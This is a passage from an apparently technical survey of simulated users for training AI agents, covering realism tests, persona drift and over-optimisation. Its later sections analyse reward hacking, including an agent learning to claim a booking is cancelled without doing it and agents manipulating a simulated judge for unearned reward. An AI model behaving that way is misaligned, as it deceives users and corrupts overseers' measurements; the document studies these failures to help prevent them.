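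This works only if the simulators err in different directions, and most don't. Mehri and colleagues compared every pair of simulators on each task. In 30% of cases the divergence was below 0.10, much smaller than the divergence between any simulator and people. UserLM differed most from the other simulators. Replacing one general assistant with another may therefore add little variety, even if they come from different companies.

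Mixing produced measurable gains, but even the best mixtures closed only a small part of the gap between simulated and real users. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence on coding from 0.246, for the better of the two, to 0.226, and on writing from 0.466 to 0.459. Combining gpt-oss-120b with UserLM reduced it on coding from 0.343 to 0.309. Adding UserLM to Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered the divergence on writing to 0.401 but slightly raised it on coding. Gemma 4 31B did worse when mixed with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly but is further from real users.

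### Two confounds

UserLM learned from WildChat conversations, some of which are also in this test, so its lead on writing may come partly from having seen the answers. Excluding UserLM, the best writing score from a single simulator is Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.466.

The other problem, which affects every simulator, is that the real users talked to ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the simulated users talked to a much newer model, Qwen3.5-122B. A better assistant gives its users less to correct, so even a perfect simulator would produce fewer corrections than the WildChat users did, and the method would count that as low recall. The real-to-real comparison doesn't correct for this, because both groups used the older assistants. How much of the gap comes from the difference in assistants is unknown. It can hardly explain all of it, since a better assistant wouldn't make people write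 "thanks, awesome" so much more often, and the simulators differ widely from one another even with the same assistant.

The choice of population to match also matters. WildChat's users found a free chatbot on a website popular with software developers, and the study used only English conversations. An airline's customers would behave differently. Mehri and colleagues didn't train any agents, so they couldn't measure how much a given reduction in divergence would improve one.

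### Ten deliberate faults

Correct proportions don't guarantee that each simulated user behaves like the person it represents. If some customers who should argue accept the refusal, and an equal number who should accept it argue, the divergence is still zero. Zhou and colleagues at UCLA and Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, deliberately put faults into simulated users to find out which faults tests of realism would detect.

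The researchers started from real sessions in which people worked with an agent to make things such as web apps, games and documents. A language model wrote a profile of each user, and GPT-5.6 Terra played that user in a new session with an assigned agent. They ran each session once with the ordinary profile and instructions, and again with one fault added. A test suite caught the fault if any of its scores dropped in the faulty sessions and the whole 95% interval for the drop was above zero.

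They tried four existing test suites, adapted to these sessions. SimulatorArena has a judge model rate, among other things, how closely the simulated user's writing and manner match the real user's. VISTA checks whether the simulated user sticks to the given profile, knowledge and goal. SWE-Together, from software engineering, checks whether the simulated user asks for what the real one asked for. The fourth was the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index.

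| Fault in the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | missed | missed | missed |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does | caught | caught | caught |
| Approves broken work | caught | missed | missed |
| Stops too early | missed | missed | caught |
| States all requirements at the start | caught | caught | caught |
| Pursues a different goal | missed | caught | missed |
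| Forgets the requirements | missed | missed | caught |
| Writes in a different style | caught | missed | caught |
| Helps the agent debug | caught | caught | caught |
| Switches language | caught | caught | missed |

Of the ten, SimulatorArena caught six, VISTA five and SWE-Together six. The User-Sim Index caught none, so the table has no column for it. The three suites in the table don't all miss the same ones, and a developer who used all three would have caught nine.

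Favouritism is a serious exception. The faulty user excuses one agent's mistakes and praises it more warmly, but keeps the right goal, requirements and style. It seems entirely realistic, yet anyone using it to compare agents would get the wrong ranking. Favouritism can be unintentional, since language models tend to judge their own text more favourably.

Some faults raised the scores. All three of VISTA's scores went up when the simulated user approved broken work, presumably because a satisfied user has fewer chances to depart from the profile. A developer who trained only on the highest-scoring conversations would therefore select for users who approve broken work.

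### Agent ranking, population and single user

The UCLA and Arena team responded with a suite of its own, which scores a simulator from 0 to 100 at three levels.

The agent-ranking level tests whether simulated users' reactions put agents in the right order. A judge model labels each of the user's messages after the first, for example as accepting, correcting or rejecting the agent's work. An agent's satisfaction score is the number of acceptances and decisions to stop, minus the number of corrections and rejections, divided by the total number of labelled reactions. The suite then ranks the agents by score and compares that ranking with a reference ranking.

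At the population level, simulated and real users are compared as groups. The comparison covers the mix of things they do, statistics such as message length, how their feedback changes after the agent makes an error, and how much of the information in the conversation they provide.

For individual users, judge models compare each simulated session with the real session it is based on. They check whether the simulated user had the same goal and requirements as the real one, wrote in a similar style and applied the same standards to the agent's work.

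One case shows why the agent ranking needs a separate check. A user wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced image files for the logo and banner, while another supplied only text prompts for the user to paste into a separate image generator. The simulated user, into which no fault had been deliberately introduced, called both results "perfect". Training an agent on those reactions would not favor producing the files over supplying the prompts.

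The new suite caught all ten faults. But the same team chose the faults, designed the suite after seeing what the others missed, and tested it on the kind of session it was built for. The suite also has more scores than others such as VISTA, and so more chances for one of them to drop. A fairer test would use faults chosen by someone else.

Some of the catches were also narrow. When the simulated user favoured one agent, agreement between the simulated and reference rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell by 0.04, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.08. SimulatorArena's equivalent fell by 0.03, which counted as a miss because the interval just touched zero. When simulated users stopped too early, the new suite's population score rose by about 8 points, because the ordinary simulated users had been writing more messages than real ones and cutting them short made the totals look more human. Only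 the checks on single users caught this fault.

Catching a fault on average over hundreds of sessions is also much easier than identifying one faulty conversation. For the five faults that affect single users, the researchers set a threshold that let through 5% of faulty conversations. The new suite's best score then kept only 10% of the sound ones, compared with 5% for random selection. Human raters who saw a sound and a faulty version of the same session identified the faulty one only 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. They did best when the user switched language, at 68%, and no better than chance when the user stated every requirement at the start. Developers therefore can't rely on reading a few transcripts to find such faults.

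The researchers then scored six simulators on 351 real sessions. Three simulators used the team's own profiles with different models, and the other three came from earlier work.

| Simulator | Agent ranking | Population | Single user | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, with GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
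| Profile with GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

None of them led at all three levels. Sonnet 5 came close, trailing Terra by only one point on single users, but SimulatorArena ranked agents better than both. That lead is based on only 36 pairs, drawn from nine agents. SimulatorArena's simulated users put about 30 pairs in the right order and Sonnet 5's about 26, while guessing would get 18. The reference ranking came from real users' sessions, but the same judge model inferred those users' satisfaction from their messages, so the ranking isn't a direct record of which agents they preferred.

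The clearer result is that a good score at one level is weak evidence of a good score at the others. MIMESIS-9B, a model trained specifically to simulate users, matched the population as well as τ²-bench's simulator did but was far behind it on single users, though it was at a disadvantage because it saw only the agent's text, not the files. Terra was best at representing single users, yet its messages contained code about three and a half times as often as real users' did. In one session, the real user complained that a game overlay wasn't updating, while Terra, playing that user, told the agent which line to fix.

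Judging a single simulated user is difficult even in principle, because the new agent says different things from the original one. In another session about a YouTube channel, the real user asked for ideas and settled on alternate history. The simulated user asked a different agent for ideas and settled on internet mysteries. The simulated user got full marks on VISTA's goal score and SWE-Together's equivalent, but the new suite recorded a major change of goal. The UCLA and Arena team regard this change as a fault that the other suites missed. But the real user named no topic in the first message, and might well have chosen differently from a different list.

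### Why rankings of simulators disagree

The same simulators can score poorly in one study and well in another. In the τ-bench experiment with 451 people, Zhou and colleagues scored UserLM, HumanLM-opinion and Gemini 3.1 Pro well below the best simulator. But in Mehri and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro and HumanLM-opinion practically tied for first on coding, and UserLM came first on writing.

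A third way to rank simulators is by how well they predict what people wrote. *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a large mixture of human conversations and responses, UserLM's perplexity was 8.4, compared with 12.5 for Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size. The mixture includes WildChat, so UserLM may have had an advantage here too.

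Much of the disagreement arises because the tests give the simulator different tasks. A τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed script, whereas UserLM learned from people pursuing their own goals. UserLM's difficulty with complicated instructions probably lowered its τ-bench score, but it would matter much less in an open conversation about an essay.

*ODYSSIM* contains some evidence for this explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 21.4 million interactions from 62 datasets. After this stage, it had the lowest perplexity of any model they compared, at 4.95, but it averaged only 41.1 out of 100 on 23 tests of simulating people, below the 48.3 of an ordinary Qwen3 assistant of the same size. Predicting people's words well was evidently not enough to carry out a specific role. Reinforcement learning on the test tasks, followed by training one model on the best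 results, raised the average to 64.6.

The finished model also did well on τ-bench, which it wasn't trained on. It scored 93.2 for reacting to the agent, compared with 93.5 for people, and its overall score was close to that of the best simulator. So a simulator can do well on more than one kind of test, although this one trailed on matching people's ratings and success rates. Zhou and colleagues caution that simulating average behaviour better doesn't mean simulating any particular population better.

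The tests also measure different things. The User-Sim Index compares the rate of each habit separately, so a simulator could match how often people are polite and how often they write short messages, yet combine the two in ways that people never do. Mehri and colleagues' groups would reveal these odd combinations, but not whether an agent succeeds as often with the simulator as it would with people. Perplexity measures how much probability a model gives to what a person wrote, so a model can score well even if the messages it generates are poor. The people in the data differ too, since the τ-bench participants were paid to play a customer while WildChat's users wanted something for themselves.

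The kind of fidelity a simulator needs therefore depends on its purpose. An airline that wants to know how often its agent will fail needs simulated customers who argue and leave as often as real ones do. If it is choosing between two agents, the simulated customers could be too polite without changing the result, if they are equally polite to both. A developer testing for rare but serious failures may even want low precision, with far more abusive or confused customers than the airline ever sees, as Mehri and colleagues acknowledge. For training, it matters most that the simulated customer reacts to a better or worse reply as a real one would. Of the measures described here, only the agent ranking and the comparison of feedback after errors come close to testing that, and both compare averages over many sessions, not two replies to the same customer.

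## How a simulated user and real people drift apart

A simulator that matches real users at first can stop matching them over three timescales. Within one conversation, a simulated airline customer who has no credit card details may invent a card number when the agent asks for one. During training, the agent may start offering vouchers that it never offered when the developer checked the simulator, and nobody knows whether the simulated customer responds to vouchers as people would. Over years, people get used to AI systems and ask them for different things, while the simulator keeps imitating users from old chat logs.

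### Losing track of the goal

The invented card number comes from *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, for which Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) read about 50 conversations in which two small models played the user. In a third of the failures they found, the simulator mixed up parts of its goal, for example by returning two items when it should have returned one and exchanged the other. In another 23%, it contradicted its instructions, as with the card number, and in 21% it ended the conversation too early or never ended it. In the rest, it ran out of turns or got stuck on one part of the goal.

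To count such failures automatically, a language model splits the simulator's instructions into parts and updates the status of each part after every turn. Some parts are tasks, such as booking a flight, and others are rules of conduct, such as revealing little about oneself. A task counts as a success once the simulator has made a fair attempt at it, even if the agent fails. A rule counts as a failure from the first time the simulator breaks it.

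On τ-bench's airline tasks, five role-played simulators succeeded at 94–98% of the tasks but kept only 41–66% of the rules of conduct. The scoring accounts for some of this difference. A simulator with a 92% chance of keeping a rule in each message would get through ten messages without breaking it only 43% of the time. The judge model was also less reliable on rules, agreeing with human annotators 73% of the time, compared with 91% on tasks. Because the scores cover whole conversations, they don't show whether the simulators were more likely to break a rule late than early.

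Before each message, Mehri and colleagues gave the simulator an updated list of what it had and hadn't done. This raised its average score by up to 5.4 points, but lowered Gemma 3 27B's score by 9 points on a harder set of tasks. They then trained small models to keep track of the goal themselves. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 82.7% to 91.5% on the airline tasks, which it had not seen in training, but only from 82.0% to 83.2% on shop tasks, which supplied half of its training goals. The training reward and the final test used the same goal-tracking method, so the model may partly have learned to suit that method.

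### Losing the character

A simulated user can pursue the right goal and still stop being the right person. Models that play depressed patients tend to be "cured" after a few turns of counselling, according to Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. They measure consistency in three ways:

- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the user's messages that a judge model considers compatible with the persona.
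- Line-to-line consistency is the share that contradicts none of the user's earlier messages.
- For question-and-answer consistency, the judge answers set questions about the user, such as whether they like crowds, from the conversation so far. It then compares the answers with those that the persona implies.

A simulated user can stay consistent with its earlier messages without fitting its persona. When Gemma 2 2B played a patient, under 2% of its messages contradicted an earlier one, but only 67% fitted the persona. A simulated patient who recovers smoothly but far too fast would get scores like these.

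Using prompt-to-line consistency as the reward in reinforcement learning raised that consistency by 38% when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model played patients and by 21% when it played students. The gain persisted in conversations of up to 60 turns. However, as Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge, real people change their minds, and the measure may penalise changes that make sense. A patient who feels better after good advice would count as inconsistent. An agent rewarded according to how the patient feels can't learn which advice helps by practising on patients who never improve.

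In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tracked the decline in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3 in the latest messages only, for a total of 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average total fell from 27.5 after four turns to 7.6 after 28.

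The researchers tried several reminders, each of which the model saw only while writing its next message.

| Reminder | After 4 turns | After 28 turns | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| "Remember your persona", at fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona again, at fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Specific advice on which symptoms to show | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

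The last column covers only the decline after turn 8, when the reminders could first have an effect. By then, the students without reminders had already lost about 8 of their total loss of 20 points. The specific advice also had an unfair advantage, because the model that wrote it could see the judges' ratings of each symptom, which were also the study's measure of success. Sending a reminder only when the score had dropped worked no better overall than sending reminders on a schedule.

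Leins and colleagues suggest that the persona loses influence as the conversation grows and the model has more text to attend to. But their study has no human baseline, and some of the drop in symptoms may be realistic, since a real student might also show fewer once the conversation moves on from the classroom.

Fine-tuning on what people wrote may help too. *Point of Order* (2025) simulates public meetings and measures how accurately a classifier can tell which speaker a model is playing. Between the early and late parts of a simulation, the classifier's accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 for prompted models and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models were steadier in 12 of 18 comparisons, and some became easier to recognise as the meeting went on.

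### How small errors add up

Even a simulator that keeps its goal and character makes errors, and these accumulate. Suppose that after a refusal, 30% of real airline customers argue and the rest accept it, while only 25% of simulated customers argue. We can compare a real customer with a simulated one by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and using it for both, which is called a coupling. Both argue if the number is below 0.25, and both accept if it is above 0.30. They differ only if it falls in between, which has probability e = 0.05.

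Now let both customers talk to copies of the same agent, which also share their random draws and so give the same reply to the same history. As long as the customers' messages have matched, the two histories are identical. If the next message matches with probability at least 1 − e at every history they reach, then all T messages match with probability at least (1 − e)ᵀ. Therefore

P(the conversations differ) ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ

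With e = 0.05, this is 1 − 0.774, or about 23%, for five turns and 64% for 20 turns. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the conversation, the average rewards with simulated and real customers can differ by no more than this bound, because matching conversations earn the same reward. If a five-turn conversation starts with a real person's opening message, only four of the five messages are simulated, and the bound falls to 19%.

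The actual gap may be much smaller. A customer who argues once and then accepts may end up with the same booking as one who accepts at once. For the bound to be useful, two messages must also count as matching when they mean the same to the agent. Two people rarely choose exactly the same words, so requiring a word-for-word match would put e close to 1.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a related bound for agents that earn a reward at every turn. In a five-turn conversation, an error in the first message can affect all five rewards, while an error in the last message can affect only one. The errors have weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 15. For ten turns the weights add up to 55, so the possible gap in total reward grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Some of that growth comes from the larger number of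 rewards.

### When training changes the agent

The 5% error has to hold at every history the agent reaches, but a developer can measure it only with an agent that already exists. Suppose the starting agent either refuses a change or offers to cancel the ticket, and the simulator predicts customers' reactions to this correctly 85% of the time. Training then teaches the agent to offer vouchers and split bookings, and the simulator predicts only 55% of reactions to those. Once the new offers make up 40% of cases, its accuracy is

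0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.73

At 80% of cases, it would be 61%. The simulator has not changed, and repeating the original test with the original agent would still give 85%.

Suh and colleagues found that the gap between assistants trained with different simulators widened as conversations got longer. They warn that their own simulator could also drift from real people. It learned from people talking to older chatbots, and an assistant that changes in training may steer conversations into situations those people never encountered.

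Google's *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simulator can cope with an unfamiliar agent. It recorded 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes. One agent tried to help. The other had a deliberately weakened search and instructions to be unhelpful and confusing. Participants' average frustration was 0.06 with the helpful agent and 0.16 with the unhelpful one. Their average satisfaction was 0.38 with the helpful agent and 0.23 with the unhelpful one.

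*ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman's (2026) blog post about the study, describes one simulator fine-tuned only on conversations with the good agent and another shown three similar conversations from the same set before writing each message. When these two simulators talked to the bad agent, both reacted much as people had, with more frustration, more requests for clarification and fewer accepted recommendations. A third simulator, which had only a prompt, stayed unnaturally polite and patient. In the reverse test, a simulator with examples from the bad agent also adapted to the good one.

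This is encouraging, because it suggests that records of people using one agent can help a simulator predict how they would treat another. But the bad agent was annoying in an obvious way, whereas training is more likely to produce an agent whose faults are hard to notice. Meshi and colleagues also tested only this one change, in one kind of shopping. They relied on a judge model to detect frustration, and it had exaggerated the difference between the two agents when it rated real conversations. None of the simulators was convincing overall, and a detector gave their conversations an average 0.4% chance of being human. The team did not train an agent with them, and Meshi and Goldman say nobody yet knows how realistic a simulator has to be for training.

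### Labels that come from the old agent

Data preparation can also make a simulator reproduce users' reactions to the old agent. Many developers have a language model read each finished conversation and label the user, for example as "easily frustrated", then give the simulator that label from the start. But the user may have been frustrated only because the old agent was unhelpful, and a simulator with this label would act frustrated even with a much better agent.

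*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. An agent recommends one of two products. Users buy the better one 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations are labeled "bought". A new agent always recommends the better product, so real users would buy 80% of the time. But the simulator is still given the label "bought" in half of its conversations, as in the old data, and behaves to match, so the measured purchase rate stays at 50%. If purchases were the reward, training an agent with this simulator would not teach it to recommend the better product.

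UserLM's goal summaries may carry a milder form of this risk, since GPT-4o wrote them after reading whole conversations. A summary might include something the user wanted only because of what the chatbot had said.

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies. The developer can give the simulator only traits that users had before the conversation, such as low patience. The simulator can infer the user's mood at each turn from the conversation so far, so that a good agent can calm the user down. Or the developer can give the simulator information about the agent it is talking to. In tests on two collections of conversations, they found that these methods removed the bias and worked with agents that the simulator had not seen in training.

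### Old logs and new users

Much of the work on simulated users depends on WildChat. Suh and colleagues trained on a part of it that contains conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. UserLM was also trained on WildChat, and Mehri and colleagues were still measuring simulators against it in 2026. Someone who asked a chatbot to reword a paragraph in 2023 might now give an agent a folder of documents and come back an hour later. A simulator could imitate users from 2023 perfectly and still give an agent no practice with this kind of request.

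Suh and colleagues made a partial check by fine-tuning a second simulator on WildChat conversations from a different period, most of them with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. Training with the first simulator had raised their assistant's score by about 22 points out of 100, and the gain was the same when the second simulator played the user. So the assistant hadn't just adapted to users of one period. But both sets of logs came from the same website, and neither can represent people who had never used that site.

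The mix of conversations on that website may also have changed. To remove openings that many users had copied and pasted, the researchers dropped any conversation whose first message contained a seven-word sequence that appeared more than 100 times. This filter removed 36% of the English conversations in the earlier set and 76% in the later one. Some of the increase comes from the later set's larger size, which makes a phrase more likely to pass 100 repeats.

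A role-played simulator can change much faster if it runs on a model that a company hosts and updates. An update could make the simulated customer easier to serve without the developer knowing. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests, the later version of Claude Sonnet was easier to serve than the earlier one. Keeping a fixed copy of the model prevents this, but the copy will fall further behind real users as they change.

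### When the agent changes what people want

The training loop gives each simulated user a fixed hidden intent, *z*, but an agent can change what real users want. Suppose 60% of a writing assistant's users want to learn to write better and 40% just want finished text. The assistant satisfies 60% of the learners and 90% of the others, or 72% overall. After months of receiving ready-made drafts, two-thirds of the learners give up on learning and ask for finished text. Overall satisfaction rises to 84%, although the assistant has not improved.

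If the developer then retrains the simulator on current users, it will be accurate but will reward writing drafts even more often. Keeping the old simulator will train the assistant for wishes that many users no longer have. More data can't settle which wishes the assistant should serve, because people really held both the old ones and the new ones.

Abdulhai and colleagues describe earlier work with simulated students that had a similar result. A teaching agent could easily persuade the students to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach, which earned it reward without better teaching. Holding the students' preferences constant removes this incentive, but good teachers sometimes change what their students want. A developer could instead let the preferences change and score the lesson by the student's original ones, but that would also penalise changes the student welcomed. To separate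 welcome changes from unwelcome ones, a developer would have to ask people afterwards what they think of the change, because chat logs don't record this.

### Keeping the simulator close to people

Suh and colleagues suggest several ways to keep a simulator accurate while the agent changes. They tried only one, starting simulations from real conversations, and used just the opening messages. A fuller version would also start from later points in those conversations and simulate only a turn or two. If each message has a 5% error, the bound on the total error is about 10% after two simulated messages, compared with 23% after five. But with so few simulated turns, the agent could fail to learn the benefit of a clarifying question that helps several turns later. It would also get less practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because the replies in the real part of each conversation come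 from another agent.

Wang and colleagues found that training an agent in full conversations with a role-played simulator worked better than training on fixed conversation histories for one task and worse for another. On mathematics tutoring, full conversations led to 89.3% correct answers, compared with 85.0% for fixed histories. On document editing, full conversations lowered the score for similarity to the target text from 32.2 before training to 26.1, while fixed histories raised it to 33.8. Fine-tuning the simulator first raised the full-conversation results to 91.5% and 34.6. However, the simulator learned from a larger model playing the user, so the improvement doesn't show that it had become more like a person.

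Another untested suggestion is to estimate how uncertain a simulated user's replies are. A developer could train several simulators on different parts of the data and end a practice conversation when the simulators disagree about what the user would say next. This would miss any error they all share, which is a serious weakness if all their data comes from one older chatbot.

Retraining the simulator on people's conversations with the latest agent would address the cause more directly, but it would bring back much of the cost that simulation was meant to avoid. Suh and colleagues therefore suggest alternating long periods of simulation with occasional rounds of human data, though they did not test this either.

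A developer can at least tell from a few hundred human reactions when the simulator needs retraining. In the voucher example, suppose that, judged by people's reactions, the simulator is right in 85% of 200 cases with the starting agent and 73% of 200 cases with the trained one. The drop of 12 points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 cases each, the same drop would be one and a half times its standard error and could well be due to chance. The second sample has to come from conversations with the trained agent, and so does any human sample used to correct the simulator's average verdict.

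## Why optimising against a simulated user can fail

An agent that trains with a simulated airline customer earns reward for good service, but it also earns reward whenever the simulator mistakes bad service for good. The argument that training will seek out these mistakes has four steps:

1. The simulator overrates some behaviour that the agent can produce.
2. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.
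3. Training therefore favours behaviour that the simulator overrates.
4. The trained agent's score therefore overstates its real value, and with more training the score may stop tracking value at all.

The simulated parents who were far too receptive to sales pitches suggest that simulators do overrate some behaviours. Training can reinforce an overrated behaviour only if the agent tries it. If one reply in 100 contains a false promise, a group of eight attempts includes at least one about 8% of the time, which is often enough for training to reinforce it over thousands of tasks. A behaviour that appears in one reply in a billion may never come up during training.

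The algorithm raises the score by design, although how thoroughly it searches varies. The selection step is arithmetic. Let A be the agent with the highest simulated score and B the agent that would serve real people best. A scores at least as high as B, and its value is no higher than B's, so

score(A) − value(A) ≥ score(B) − value(B)

The simulator therefore overrates A by at least as much as it overrates B, whatever its errors are. In practice, training moves towards A but rarely reaches it.

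The inequality doesn't give the size of the difference. If the simulator overrates every agent equally, A may be as good as B. Whether the score stops tracking value is therefore another empirical question, and sometimes the score keeps tracking it. Suh and colleagues cite an experiment in the cooperative video game Overcooked, where an agent trained with a learned model of human players coordinated with real ones.

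### Choosing the best of 100 replies

The simplest way to optimise against a simulator is to have the agent write many replies and keep the one the simulator scores highest. Suppose each reply's score is S = V + E, where V is the reply's real value and E is the simulator's error. Suppose also that V and E are independent and that each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

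Suppose a simulated user scores 100 replies, and each score is the reply's true value plus an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The highest of 100 draws from that distribution averages 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a high score, and the top-scoring reply has an expected value of about 1.77. A developer who could rank the replies by value itself would get a reply with an expected value of 2.51.

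In this example the score is twice the real value, but the simulator is still useful, because a reply picked at random has an expected value of 0. Sampling more replies also keeps raising the expected value of the one selected. The highest-scoring of 10,000 replies has an expected score of 5.45 and an expected value of 2.72.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors. The share of a high score that reflects value is

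Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(E)]

If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, this share falls to a fifth. The best of 100 then has a higher expected score (5.61) but a lower expected value (1.12).

Averaging over thousands of conversations would not remove the error E in this example, because E is fixed for each reply. The simulator would repeat it every time it saw that reply, as would a reward model fitted to noisy choices. Random errors would average out if the simulator made a fresh one each time it saw the same reply. A reply that won approval by luck in one conversation would then miss out by bad luck in another, so training would not consistently favour it.

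Using several simulators reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose ten simulators each have an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging their scores raises the expected value of the best of 100 from 1.77 with one simulator to 2.01, and adding more simulators could not raise it above 2.05. With independent errors, ten simulators would reach 2.39.

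### Extreme and systematic errors

With normal errors, a reply with a very high score is usually very good and also overrated by chance. This changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. The table compares normal errors with errors from Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. Value is normally distributed in both cases.

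| Score | Expected value with normal errors | Expected value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

If value and error are both normally distributed, a score of 20 most likely splits evenly between them, because two draws of 10 are far more likely than one of 20. If the error is heavy-tailed, the score more likely comes from a single huge error, and the reply is probably ordinary. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that under such conditions, the expected value falls back to that of an average reply as the required score rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

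Heavy-tailed errors are probably not the main danger with simulated approval, because a thumbs up is worth at most 1, so no single error can be huge. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also seemed to have light tails. But their proof that light-tailed errors are harmless assumes that the errors are independent of value, and they suspect that real errors are not.

Such errors are systematic, meaning they depend on the kind of reply the agent gives. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. Such a model may score answers higher the longer they get, without limit, and an agent can then earn reward by writing far more than anyone wants.

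Optimising against a simulated user can fail even when the errors in its scores average zero at every level of reply quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the scores are exact for very good and very bad replies but noisy for middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling replies with large errors in their favour, so searching harder for high scores stops yielding better replies.

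An agent's real performance may improve even while it exploits an error, so a rising success rate doesn't rule out exploitation. In *CriticHack* (2026), optimising a learned reward made robots succeed more often but also act on the wrong object more often.

### When "it is done" beats doing the work

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel a booking. If the agent tries, it succeeds 70% of the time, and it reports the result honestly. The simulated customer approves of 90% of the successes and 20% of the admitted failures, so honest work earns an average reward of

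0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

The agent could also write "it is done" without touching the booking. Let *f* be the simulated customer's approval rate for this false report, and *q* the share of conversations in which the agent makes it. The average reward is

(1 − q) × 0.69 + q × f

This rises with *q* whenever *f* is above 0.69. Training makes the false report rarer at an approval rate of 68%, but slowly makes it more common at 70%. If nothing else intervenes, the agent in the second case eventually makes the false report every time.

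A simulated customer who sees only the messages can't tell a false report from a true one, so *f* would be about 0.9. Training would then raise approval from 69% to 90% while the share of bookings that the agent really cancels falls from 70% to zero. Making the agent more capable doesn't remove the problem. If the agent succeeds in a fraction *s* of cases, its approval rate for honest work is 0.2 + 0.7*s*, which is below 0.9 unless it never fails.

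The agent could instead try to cancel the booking and lie only if the cancellation fails. That also earns 0.9, so approval alone gives the agent no reason to prefer either kind of lying.

One remedy is to show the simulated customer the actual booking in a share *c* of conversations. If the customer never approves a lie it can see, a false report earns 0.9(1 − c) on average. Showing the booking in 24% of conversations is then enough to make honest work earn more than always lying. After a failed attempt, however, the alternative to lying is an honest admission, which earns only 0.2, so the booking has to be shown in about 78% of conversations before honesty earns more. If the simulated customer approved of 60% of honest admissions, 34% would be enough.

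### Rule-based rewards

A program that inspects the database would give every false report a reward of 0, however pleased the simulated customer was. Errors in the simulator would still matter, because the simulator determines which conversations occur and therefore which of the agent's habits lead to a correct database.

For example, an agent might ask for the reservation number, new date, payment card and seat preference in one message. Suppose simulated customers answer everything correctly 95% of the time, but real customers do so only 40% of the time. Suppose also that asking for one thing at a time leads to the right booking 85% of the time with either group. Training in simulation will then favour the single message, although separate questions work better with real customers.

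*LOGIGEN* (2026), which trains agents with a database check, reports that a more predictable simulator led to higher training reward but worse results on τ²-bench. A simulator that knows the answer can also reveal it. In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026), agents learned to write long answers that confused the model acting as user and judge into revealing hidden information or giving them unearned reward.

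### How value rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of over-optimisation in 2022. They wanted to know how far a developer could optimise against a reward model before real value fell, but asking people at every step would have cost too much. Instead, they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as real value. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised replies against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

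The gold score rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised agent's replies and the starting agent's. The constant α reflects how quickly R rises at first, and β reflects how quickly errors overtake that rise. For best-of-n, R peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, R returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

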